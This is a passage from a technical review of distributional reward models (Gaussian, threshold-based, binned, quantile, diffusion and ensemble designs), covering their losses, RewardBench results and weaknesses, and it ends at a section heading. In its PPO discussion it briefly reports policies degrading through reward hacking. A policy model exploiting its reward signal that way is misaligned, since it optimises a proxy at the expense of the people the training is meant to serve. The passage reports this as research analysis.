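The integral has no simple solution, so training estimates it by random sampling. The logistic function $\sigma$ adds noise of a fixed size, so scaling the means and standard deviations together no longer leaves the preference probability exactly unchanged. A gap of 1 between the means, with both standard deviations equal to 1, gives a probability of about 67.5%, and doubling all three numbers gives about 73%. But a gap of 0.73 with no spread also gives about 67.5%, so the probability for a single pair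 does not determine the variance.

Sun and colleagues argue that a standard deviation is misleading on its own, because its size matters only in relation to the gaps between means. They measure how far two answers' distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$BC=\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\ \exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).$$

The Bhattacharyya coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. It is 0.88 both for a gap of 1 between the means with standard deviations of 1 and 1, and for a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2 and 2, so it does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the scores. For a gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.2, it is 0.47, although the Gaussian formula predicts the same votes in all three cases.

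PURM measures uncertainty about an answer as the average overlap between its score distribution and those of many other answers, so the measure depends on the answer's mean as well as its spread. If the other answers all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1, while an answer with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.14. PURM therefore assigns low uncertainty to an unusually high score, which is a problem when the score is an error.

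On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter PURM scored 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for a Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the average of five Bradley–Terry models, which takes five times as much compute to run. To test the uncertainty measure, Sun and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels. PURM's average uncertainty rose as that share approached half, then fell once most labels were reversed. Uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. Sun and colleagues conclude that the measure detects both disagreement and a lack of relevant training data.

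These tests don't show that the model learned useful standard deviations. Reversing labels at random shrinks the best-fitting gap between means, as it would in a single-score model, and smaller gaps raise the overlap even if the standard deviations stay the same. Smaller gaps could also explain the higher overlap on unfamiliar text. The reversals were spread over the whole dataset, so the test couldn't show whether PURM can identify the particular answers people disagree about.

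Training on ratings avoids the problem of scale because the standard deviation is in rating points. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train URM on HelpSteer2's ratings to predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each attribute. One version uses maximum likelihood, and its loss for a rating $R$ is $\log s+(R-\mu)^2/(2s^2)$, plus a constant. If three people rated an answer 4, 4 and 1, the best fit to their ratings would be a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. But URM's loss takes only one score per attribute for each answer. When a dataset combines each answer's ratings into one score, the standard deviation can only reflect how much scores vary among similar answers, which mixes disagreement between raters with the model's prediction errors.

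The other version of URM draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the rating. On average this loss equals $(\mu-R)^2+s^2$. It is lowest when the predicted standard deviation $s$ is zero, however much the raters disagree, so the model can't learn from this loss where they disagree.

Yet this version did best on RewardBench. Starting from the existing reward model FsfairX, it scored 89.9, compared with 88.3 for an otherwise identical model without a variance and 87.6 for the maximum-likelihood version. With a Skywork model as the starting point, the scores were 92.9, 92.0 and 91.7, in the same order. Lou and colleagues credit the gain to modelling preferences as distributions. More likely, the random draws worked as regularisation, since the maximum-likelihood version, which does fit a variance, scored below the model without one.

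### Adding two thresholds

Fang and colleagues keep the comparisons and add labels for single answers. Each label records whether an answer's value reaches a fixed threshold, which they call an anchor. With two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, the labels sort answers into something like bad, normal and good. In the Gaussian model, the probability of reaching threshold $\tau_k$ is

$$q_k=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

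Writing $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations, $\mu-\tau_1=s z_1$ and $\mu-\tau_2=s z_2$. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the mean:

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s z_1.$$

If an answer reaches thresholds of $-1$ and 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, then $z_1=1.282$ and $z_2=-0.524$, so the standard deviation is $2/1.806=1.107$ and the mean is $-1+1.107\times 1.282=0.419$. An answer with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.3 would almost always reach $-1$ but would reach 1 only about 3% of the time. Using the same thresholds for every prompt also makes scores comparable across prompts.

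The thresholds have to be far apart. In the example, overestimating the 0.9 probability by two percentage points lowers the calculated standard deviation by about 6%. With thresholds of $-0.1$ and 0.1, the same error in the probability of reaching the lower threshold would lower the standard deviation by about a quarter. Extreme thresholds don't work well either, because nearly all answers fall on the same side of them.

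The comparison loss uses soft labels, and the threshold loss is the negative log-probability of the band an answer falls in. The example answer has probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% for the three bands. Fang and colleagues add the two losses, giving the threshold loss a weight of 0.1. They also prove a bound on the error in the estimated means and standard deviations. The bound has a separate term for each dataset, so adding comparisons can't make up for a shortage of threshold labels.

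On simulated data with known means and standard deviations, the model with thresholds recovered both, while the Gaussian model trained only on comparisons didn't. The simulation drew each answer's threshold labels from the same distribution of values that produced the votes, as the theory requires.

### Results with real preference data

For the main experiments, Fang and colleagues used four datasets with split votes: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each. They dropped pairs with tied votes. The reward models were Llama-3 models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Threshold labels came from a Skywork reward model or from a judge model, either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for eight combinations of model size and dataset.

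| Size and training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Plain Gaussian | Thresholds from Skywork | Thresholds from V4-Pro | Thresholds from V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
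| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

The plain Gaussian model is about as accurate as Bradley–Terry on average, though individual results range from 3.5 points worse to 5.7 points better. Models with thresholds beat Bradley–Terry in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Their gains are large on MultiPref but often only a point or two elsewhere. The published figures don't include error ranges.

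Calibration usually improved too. Fang and colleagues measured it partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For the 8-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, the score was 0.203 for Bradley–Terry, 0.178 for the plain Gaussian and 0.151 with Skywork's thresholds. But on HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian of the same size scored 0.119, better than the models with thresholds from Skywork (0.129) and V4-Flash (0.132). It was also more accurate than both.

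A second preference benchmark, PPE-P, also has exceptions. Among the 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry was right on 59.3% of pairs and the model with V4-Flash's thresholds on 58.2%. Among the 1-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer3, Bradley–Terry scored 59.0% and the model with V4-Pro's thresholds 58.3%.

Fang and colleagues then used the 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref to select answers and to train a policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their gold evaluator was UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model. In best-of-N with up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, the models with thresholds selected better answers than the baselines did, and the one with Skywork's thresholds did best.

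The differences were clearer when policies were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Policies trained with the threshold models kept their high gold scores throughout. The plain Gaussian model and a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels had matched soft-label Bradley–Terry in best-of-N, but policies trained with them soon got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. So adding a variance without thresholds gave no protection against this decline here, though training on soft labels gave some. All of these results measure agreement with another reward model, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

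### Whose disagreement the variance measures

The identification proof assumes that the threshold labels and the votes reflect the same population's values. If 30% of people think an answer reaches the upper threshold, about 30% of its labels should mark it as reaching that threshold. In the real experiments, Skywork or a DeepSeek judge scored each answer, and Fang and colleagues put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The judges rated six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity, from 1 to 10, and a fixed formula combined the ratings. They ran at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates random variation.

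An answer in the top quarter of Skywork's scores therefore always gets the label "above both thresholds", even if half of all readers hate it. If the network could predict Skywork's scores perfectly, the threshold loss would be lowest with a standard deviation near zero for every answer. The standard deviation learned from these labels mostly reflects how accurately the network can predict another model's score, which is closer to model uncertainty than to disagreement among people.

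The human votes still influence the result, because they constrain the ratio of the gap to the spread. The final standard deviation therefore mixes human disagreement with uncertainty about an AI system's opinion, and its value doesn't show how much comes from each. In PersonalLLM, even the votes come from ten reward models, so that variance contains no direct human disagreement.

The threshold labels are also extra training data from capable models. Of the models that supplied them, the Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, V4-Pro 86.1% and V4-Flash 81.7%. The baselines didn't use these labels, so the higher accuracy could come mostly from imitating a better reward model, with little contribution from the variance. A fairer baseline would use the same threshold labels but give every answer the same standard deviation. Some students outscored the models that supplied their labels, but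 this doesn't show that the variance helped. For example, the 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8% with V4-Pro's thresholds and 87.6% with V4-Flash's, but they had also learned from human votes, and Bradley–Terry reached 87.1% there without threshold labels.

Fang and colleagues find that thresholds weaken the correlation between the means and standard deviations. The predicted standard deviation then adds information that the mean lacks, but that information could still be about Skywork's scores rather than human ratings. Checking this would require collecting several human ratings of each answer and seeing whether they vary more when the predicted standard deviation is high. Fang and colleagues compare predicted and true standard deviations only in simulation.

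Human ratings could also supply the threshold labels. A developer could use HelpSteer2's individual ratings to record which raters gave an answer at least 2 and which gave it at least 4. An answer rated 4, 4 and 1 would reach both thresholds for two raters and neither for the third, so its labels would include the disagreement that a single AI score leaves out. Three ratings are too few to estimate one answer's spread well, but the network could combine ratings across thousands of similar answers.

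## Models that predict bins, quantiles or samples

A normal distribution has only one peak. If half of an answer's raters give it 1 and the other half give it 5, the best-fitting normal distribution is centred on 3, a rating that nobody gave. Three other designs can put one peak at 1 and another at 5. A categorical model gives each possible score its own probability. A quantile model predicts the score that 5% of the ratings should fall below, and does the same for 10%, 15% and so on. A diffusion model generates random scores that together represent the distribution. All three can also output two peaks when people don't disagree, so whether the peaks reflect disagreement depends on what the model learned them from.

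### Probabilities for score bins

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling*, sort people's judgements of an answer into six categories, each with a fixed reward:

| | Helpful | Neutral | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

The reward model DPRM predicts the share of people who would choose each category. For policy training, it multiplies each share by the category's reward and adds up the results. An answer that 70% of people find helpful and harmless, and 30% find unhelpful and harmful, gets a reward of $0.7\times 1-0.3\times 3=-0.2$.

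The training loss is the optimal transport cost, which is computed by moving probability between categories until the predicted distribution matches the true one. Each move adds the amount of probability moved times the difference between the two categories' rewards, and the loss is the smallest possible total. Suppose 90% of people choose "helpful, harmless" and 10% choose "neutral, harmless". Two predictions both give 90% to "helpful, harmless", but the first puts the other 10% on "not helpful, harmless" and the second puts it on "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, is the same for both because it depends only on the probability given to the categories people chose. The transport cost is $0.1\times 1.5=0.15$ for the first and $0.1\times 3.5=0.35$ for the second.

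But this loss doesn't change when probability moves between "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful", because both have a reward of −1. If everyone finds an answer helpful and harmful, a model that predicts everyone will find it not helpful and harmless has a loss of zero.

The loss also needs several judgements of each answer. Suppose 60% of people would give an answer a reward of 1 and 40% would give it −1, but each training example contains only one person's judgement. Predicting the true split gives an average loss of 0.96, while putting all the probability on 1 gives 0.8. The model would therefore learn to predict only the majority's reward instead of the split.

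Li and colleagues avoided this by training DPRM on a whole distribution for each answer. Because they had no human data of this kind, they used a commercial language model to estimate the distributions for 24,000 answers, then adjusted the estimates using votes the model cast as various personas. DPRM therefore learned from one language model's estimates of how people disagree.

In a test on unfamiliar prompts, human judges chose the best answer from five models. The policy trained with DPRM won 29.7% of the time, and a policy trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model won 17.0%. A policy trained with a cross-entropy version of DPRM, which also predicts six categories, won only 17.8%. A version trained with the Wasserstein distance, a loss closely related to DPRM's, won 21.9%. Predicting a distribution seems to have added little by itself, and the rest of the gain came from the choice of loss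 or from chance.

The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM), from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), has nine bins and can learn from ordinary preference pairs. It prompts a language model to score an answer from 1 to 9, then rescales the probabilities of the nine digits as the next token so that they add up to 1. This requires no extra layer and only one pass through the network. The scale stops at 9 because language models usually process larger numbers as several tokens.

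If $p_c(i)$ is the probability that the chosen answer scores $i$, and $p_r(j)$ the probability that the rejected one scores $j$, training maximises the chance that the chosen answer scores higher:

$$P(c\succ r)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_c(i)\sum_{j<i}p_r(j).$$

If the chosen answer has a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 4, and the rejected answer always gets a 6, the chosen answer scores higher with probability 0.7 and the loss is $-\log 0.7\approx 0.36$. Moving some of the chosen answer's probability up by one score never increases the loss, and neither does moving some of the rejected answer's probability down by one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves this and concludes that training drives the chosen answer's distribution towards 9 and the rejected answer's towards 1.

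The formula counts a tie as a failure. Suppose everyone finds two answers average, so votes between them split 50–50. Predicting that both always score 5 would be natural, but it makes the loss infinite because neither answer ever scores higher than the other. The loss is as low as possible if one answer always scores 5 and the other scores 4 half the time and 6 half the time, and it is just as low if the 4 and 6 are replaced by 1 and 9. Training on comparisons alone can therefore produce two peaks for an answer that nobody feels strongly about, and it doesn't determine how far apart the peaks should be.

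The OPRM paper interprets a wide distribution as low confidence and separate peaks as disagreement between annotators. It doesn't test either interpretation against repeated human ratings. The model's 130,000 training examples come mainly from two public preference datasets.

They also trained a version with quality labels, which mark each answer as bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). At first, the loss counted only scores inside the labelled bands, which removed the incentive to separate two answers further once each was in its band. The final method, region flooding tuning, therefore counts a wider set of score combinations. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, and the developers corrected them for maths and coding answers that were verifiably wrong. As with the AI-generated thresholds in the previous section, there is only one label per answer, so the labels contain no disagreement.

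The quality labels made the model better calibrated but not more accurate overall. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error of the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. This metric compares the predicted band with a single correct band for each answer, so it measures whether confident predictions are right, not whether the distribution matches the spread of people's opinions. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 74.2% without the labels and 73.9% with them. Labels from human experts helped more. On role-play answers, they improved a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mixed data from 68.1% to 70.2%, while a Bradley–Terry model scored 66.3%.

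The fairest test of the nine bins changed only the loss. Replacing OPRM's loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

Bins are coarse, so two good answers often have the same most likely score. Ranking answers by that score lowered OPRM's performance by 8.7% to 17.5% because of ties. OPRM avoids most ties by ranking answers by their average predicted score, which can take any value between 1 and 9. The exact boundaries between bands matter much less, since dividing a 0-to-9 scale unevenly changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points.

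### Quantiles and the pinball loss

A quantile model fixes the probabilities in advance and predicts the scores that go with them. At level $\tau=0.25$, for example, it predicts the score that a quarter of the ratings should fall below. The pinball loss for a rating $R$ and a predicted quantile $q$ is

$$\ell_\tau(R,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(R-q) & \text{if } R\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-R) & \text{if } R<q.\end{cases}$$

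At $\tau=0.25$, the loss for a prediction that is too high is three times the loss for one that is too low by the same amount. Minimizing the loss therefore puts the prediction where a quarter of the ratings are below it.

Suppose ten people rate an answer, and six give it 4 while four give it 1. At $\tau=0.25$, predicting 1 gives a total loss of $6\times 0.25\times 3=4.5$, and predicting 4 gives $4\times 0.75\times 3=9$. Predicting 2.5, halfway between, gives 6.75, so the best prediction is 1. At $\tau=0.75$, predicting 1 gives a total loss of 13.5 and predicting 4 gives 3, so the best prediction is 4. The two quantiles match the two groups' ratings, whereas minimizing squared error would give the average, 2.8.

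Dorka's quantile model, QRM, uses the frozen features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model and the same 19 attributes as ArmoRM. For each attribute, it has 19 linear models, one for each quantile level from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. That makes 361 models, each fitted to at most 60,000 ratings.

Dorka fits each quantile level separately, so the predictions can come out in the wrong order. Two linear models with different slopes must cross somewhere, and past that point the predicted 30% quantile is lower than the 25% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. Sorting the predictions restores the order but doesn't correct the error that made them cross. Even perfect quantiles between 5% and 95% would also miss rare opinions, such as when 3% of people find an answer appalling.

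QRM gets an overall distribution by taking a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at each level. The weights come from a gating network like ArmoRM's, which QRM trains using the mean of the overall distribution. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but a mixture averages probabilities, not quantiles. Suppose everyone gives an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal. A mixture would have peaks at 0 and 1, but QRM's method gives 0.5 at every level, so its distribution has a single peak with no spread.

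QRM's final distribution can also show disagreement about an answer's overall score when raters agree on it. Suppose half the raters give an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. If the two attributes have equal weight, every rater's weighted average is 0.5. But each attribute has half its ratings at 0 and half at 1, so QRM's final distribution has peaks at 0 and 1. The method effectively assumes that raters who score an answer low on one attribute also score it low on the others.

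A peak within one attribute is easier to interpret, but QRM, like URM, is trained on one score per answer and attribute. Two peaks could therefore mean either that raters disagree or that the features don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. For future work, Dorka suggests training on conflicting annotations of the same answer.

QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, and ArmoRM scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better during training. The 0.4-point difference is too small to support that, particularly as ArmoRM scored higher on the safety questions (92.2 to 91.1).

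### Turning noise into reward samples

Wang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Reward Models*, generate rewards from random noise using diffusion, a technique best known for generating images. They take FsfairX, an existing Llama-3 reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, and replace the layer that outputs its score with a diffusion head, a network of 12 million parameters. The rest of FsfairX stays frozen. One version learns from ratings and another from preference pairs.

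The ratings version trains on ArmoRM's collection of 569,000 rated examples, with up to 19 attributes each. A training step goes as follows:

1. The frozen model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $h$.
2. The training program picks a random noise level $t$ from 1 to 1,000 and draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for each attribute.
3. It mixes the true rating $r_0$ with the noise, $r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at high ones.
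4. The head receives $r_t$, $t$ and $h$ and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, counting only the attributes that have a rating.

For example, if the rating is 0.8, the noise is 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$, the noisy rating is $0.6\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.5=0.88$. The head should predict the noise, 0.5. If it predicts 0.3, the squared error is 0.04.

This method can learn two peaks even though squared error normally teaches a network to predict an average, because the average it predicts depends on the noisy rating and the amount of noise. Suppose that half the ratings for one kind of answer are 1 and half are −1. When there is a lot of noise, a noisy rating of 0.3 could have come from either, so the head predicts a value in between. When there is little noise, a noisy rating of 0.9 almost certainly came from 1, so the head predicts a value close to 1. Sampling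 starts with pure noise and removes it gradually. The head first pulls the value weakly towards the middle and later pulls it strongly towards the nearer peak, so different starting values end up at different peaks.

To score an answer, the model starts with random noise for all 19 attributes and removes it in ten steps. At each step, the head predicts the noise once with the text and once without it. (It can do this because training sometimes replaces $h$ with a fixed substitute.) The model then exaggerates the influence of the text, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

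$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+7\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

If the predictions are 0.2 without the text and 0.3 with it, the model uses 0.9. It produces 32 samples this way, which form the reward distribution. The answer's single score is the average over all samples and attributes.

A factor of 1 would use the prediction the head was trained to make. A factor of 7 goes far beyond that prediction, which matters for interpreting the samples because they no longer follow the learned distribution. On RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four answers, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.6% with a factor of 1 and 65.6% with a factor of 7.

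Accuracy also fell as the number of steps rose, from 65.6% with ten steps to 51.3% with 50 and 49.4% with 100, even though smaller steps normally follow the denoising process more precisely. The settings that rank answers best may therefore be poor for measuring disagreement.

Sampling adds a little time. Scoring one answer takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the original FsfairX and 48 for QRM. Nearly all the extra time comes from the ten steps, since the 32 samples run in parallel. Individual samples are unreliable, which is a bigger drawback. With one sample instead of 32, the ratings version's accuracy on RewardBench 2 falls from 65.6% to 56.5%.

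### Invented scores for preference pairs

Training a diffusion head requires a number to add noise to, and a preference pair doesn't contain one. For the version trained on 273,000 pairs, Wang and colleagues therefore assign a score of 0.5 to every chosen answer and −0.5 to every rejected answer, however strong the annotator's preference was. The head learns to remove noise from these scores as before. A second loss, with half the weight, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the head's estimates of the two noise-free scores, which pushes the estimates further apart.

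Suppose answers of a certain kind win 70% of their comparisons. The first loss alone would train the head to generate 0.5 in 70% of samples and −0.5 in the other 30%. The researchers chose the positions of these two peaks, so the distribution contains only the 70% win rate, which a single number could express.

The two peaks don't have to come from disagreement either. An answer that everyone considers average may win half its comparisons because half of its rivals are worse, and so may an answer that half the population loves and half hates. The invented scores are the same for both, so the head would learn the same two peaks unless the second loss happened to separate the two answers. This version's distributions can at best show how predictable an answer's wins and losses are.

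In practice, its samples may not have had two clear peaks. Its accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 64.4% when it used one sample instead of 32, and it should have fallen much further if samples for the same answer had often landed on opposite peaks. This version probably behaves much like a single-score model, perhaps because of the second loss or the guidance factor.

### Benchmark results

Wang and colleagues compare reward models by their average score over six measures from five benchmarks. The ratings version of the diffusion model averages 66.2 and the pairs version 65.8. The table compares the ratings version with other models of about the same size. Its last column leaves out one measure from the RMB benchmark.

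| Model | Output | Average of six | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One score | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| QRM | Quantiles | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| FsfairX | One score | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| URM | Mean and variance | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, ratings version | Samples | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One score | 76.9 | 76.0 |

The diffusion model's lead over QRM depends entirely on RMB, where its score of 78.0 covers only tests with pairs of answers. ArmoRM's 64.6 isn't directly comparable because it averages those tests with harder ones in which the model picks the best of several answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives the breakdown, and on pairs alone ArmoRM scores 78.7 for helpfulness and 66.3 for harmlessness. The diffusion model's average over both kinds of test, calculated from another table by Wang and colleagues, is about 70.4, which lowers its overall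 average from 66.2 to about 65.0.

That score is still higher than ArmoRM's, but less than a point above FsfairX's, if FsfairX's RMB score also covers both kinds of test. The diffusion head replaced FsfairX's scoring layer, so FsfairX's score shows how well the frozen features already worked without the diffusion head.

Wang and colleagues say that ArmoRM and QRM have the same training data and backbone as the diffusion model, and so attribute the improvement to the head. But their results use QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, which has a Llama-3.1 backbone, while the diffusion model has a Llama-3 backbone. Dorka's original QRM, which also used Llama-3, would have been a closer match.

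The comparison with ArmoRM uses the right backbone, but the two models differ in more than their type of output. The diffusion model replaces ArmoRM's linear layer with a three-block transformer and its gating network with a plain average of the attributes. A comparison with an ordinary network of the same size, trained to predict the ratings directly, would have shown whether diffusion caused the gain.

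They also chose the diffusion model's settings by its performance on RewardBench 2, which counts towards the average. Even so, ArmoRM scores higher on that benchmark, 66.5 to 65.6. Over ten repetitions with different random samples, the diffusion model averaged 65.1 on RewardBench 2 and 65.9 overall, so random sampling has little effect on the average. All ten used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

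Skywork-Reward-V2 outputs a single score and beats the diffusion model by more than ten points. Wang and colleagues point out that the strongest reward models are trained on tens of millions of preferences, far more than their diffusion model. For these benchmarks, the amount and quality of training data probably matter much more than the form of the output. Halving the diffusion model's data lowered its average by 1.1 points.

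### Comparison with human ratings

Benchmarks that count correct choices don't test whether the predicted distribution is right. Wang and colleagues tested this on the version of HelpSteer2 that keeps every rater's score, by comparing the ratings version's samples for each answer with the human ratings of that answer. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, so lower is better. The best simple alternative was usually an "empirical prior", which predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer.

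| Attribute and model | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, empirical prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, diffusion | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, empirical prior | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model does better on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it does better only on the Wasserstein distance and slightly worse on the other two, which compare the probability of each rating without considering how far apart the ratings are. A model can reduce the Wasserstein distance just by predicting which answers get high or low ratings, so the result is only weak evidence that the diffusion model can predict where people disagree. The comparison also leaves out the other distributional models. A Gaussian or categorical model that adjusts its prediction to each answer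 might do as well.

In a second, more direct test of disagreement, Wang and colleagues counted how often the model's samples for an answer formed separate clusters. For helpfulness, this happened for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness are almost the same.

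The model detects some disagreement, but its samples often form separate clusters even when the raters agreed. When the samples for an answer form separate clusters, the chance that its helpfulness ratings are at least two points apart rises only from 43% to about 53%. A developer could use the clusters to estimate which of two large sets of answers is more divisive, but the clusters aren't reliable for a single answer.

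### Choosing answers and training policies

The samples were more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. To compare two answers, Wang and colleagues calculated how often a sample for one exceeds a sample for the other, and treated results near 50% as uncertain. Dropping the most uncertain 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. On PPE's correctness tests, where the model chooses among answers to questions with checkable solutions, dropping the same share raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. The experiments don't include the simpler method of skipping pairs that a single-score model scores nearly equally.

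The spread of the samples hardly helped when the model had to choose an answer every time. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's average score, to avoid answers with uncertain rewards, improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With 32 candidates on the PPE tests, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%.

Wang and colleagues also used three reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and GPT-4.1 graded the results on two chat benchmarks.

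| Reward model | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion, ratings version | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model did best on both benchmarks, but it led FsfairX by 0.7 points on one and 1.2 on the other, with no error ranges. All the Arena-Hard scores are so close to zero that the benchmark can hardly separate these policies. PPO received only the average of the samples, so even a larger lead wouldn't have shown that the policy benefited from the rest of the distribution.

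## Uncertainty over the whole reward function: ensembles, Bayesian heads and groups of annotators

The models in the last two sections give each answer its own distribution, which loses any connection between the scores of different answers. Suppose half of all readers love a sarcastic reply and half hate it, and the same is true of a reply full of emoji. The same readers may love both, or the readers who love sarcasm may be the ones who hate emoji. In either case, each reply's distribution on a five-point scale has half its probability at 5 and half at 1. But the difference matters to a developer who can show both replies, because every reader gets a reply they love in the second case and only half do in the first.

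The Gaussian and nine-bin models treat the two scores as independent when they compare replies. In this example, independence would mean that a quarter of readers love both replies, a quarter love neither and half love exactly one, which is wrong in both cases.

A set of complete reward functions can preserve the relationship between the scores of different answers, because each function scores every answer. One function could give two replies 5 and 5 while another gives them 1 and 1, or one could give them 5 and 1 while the other gives them 1 and 5. In ensembles and Bayesian models, the functions are different guesses at a single reward, and their spread represents model uncertainty. In other methods, each function represents part of the population, and the spread represents disagreement.

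### Why an ensemble's spread shrinks

The simplest ensemble is several reward models trained on the same preferences from different random starting points, sometimes with a different random resample of the data for each. Their average score is the reward, and the standard deviation of their scores measures the uncertainty. The scores can differ only where the data don't determine the score.

As votes accumulate, the ensemble members' predictions converge, even if people still disagree. If 100 people split 60–40 between two answers, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is 0.405, with a standard error of about 0.20, so members trained on different resamples would have noticeably different gaps. With 10,000 votes and the same split, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and all the members predict, with almost no spread, that about 60% of people prefer the first answer.

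An appendix to *RewardUQ* gives a standard formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Count a vote as 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise. If member $k$ predicts a probability $p_k$ that it wins, and the average prediction is $\bar p$, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)+\mathrm{mean}_k\left[p_k(1-p_k)\right].$$

The left-hand side is the total variance of the vote. The first term on the right is model uncertainty, and the second is the randomness that would remain if we knew which member was right. Two members that predict 50% and 70% have a total variance of 0.24, of which only 0.01 is model uncertainty. Two members that predict 20% and 100% have the same average and total variance, but 0.16 of that variance is model uncertainty. A single-score model that predicts 60% can't distinguish these cases.

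An ensemble takes less compute to train if its members are small networks, or heads, that share one frozen language model and score its internal representation of the answer. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. If the frozen model represents two answers identically, every head gives both the same score, so the heads can't disagree about which is better. Adapters, small sets of extra weights spread through the layers of the language model, let each member form its own representation, and *RewardUQ* trains eight. It also tests dropout, which scores the answer several times with a single network, switching off different random parts each time.

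The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so in all such ensembles, members' scores can differ by a constant even when their preferences are the same. Suppose three members score answers A and B at 1 and 0, 2 and 1, and 3 and 2. All three put A one point ahead, yet each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 1. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. A second penalty keeps each head's weights near their random starting values, so that the heads don't all become alike where the data provide little information.

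### A Bayesian last layer

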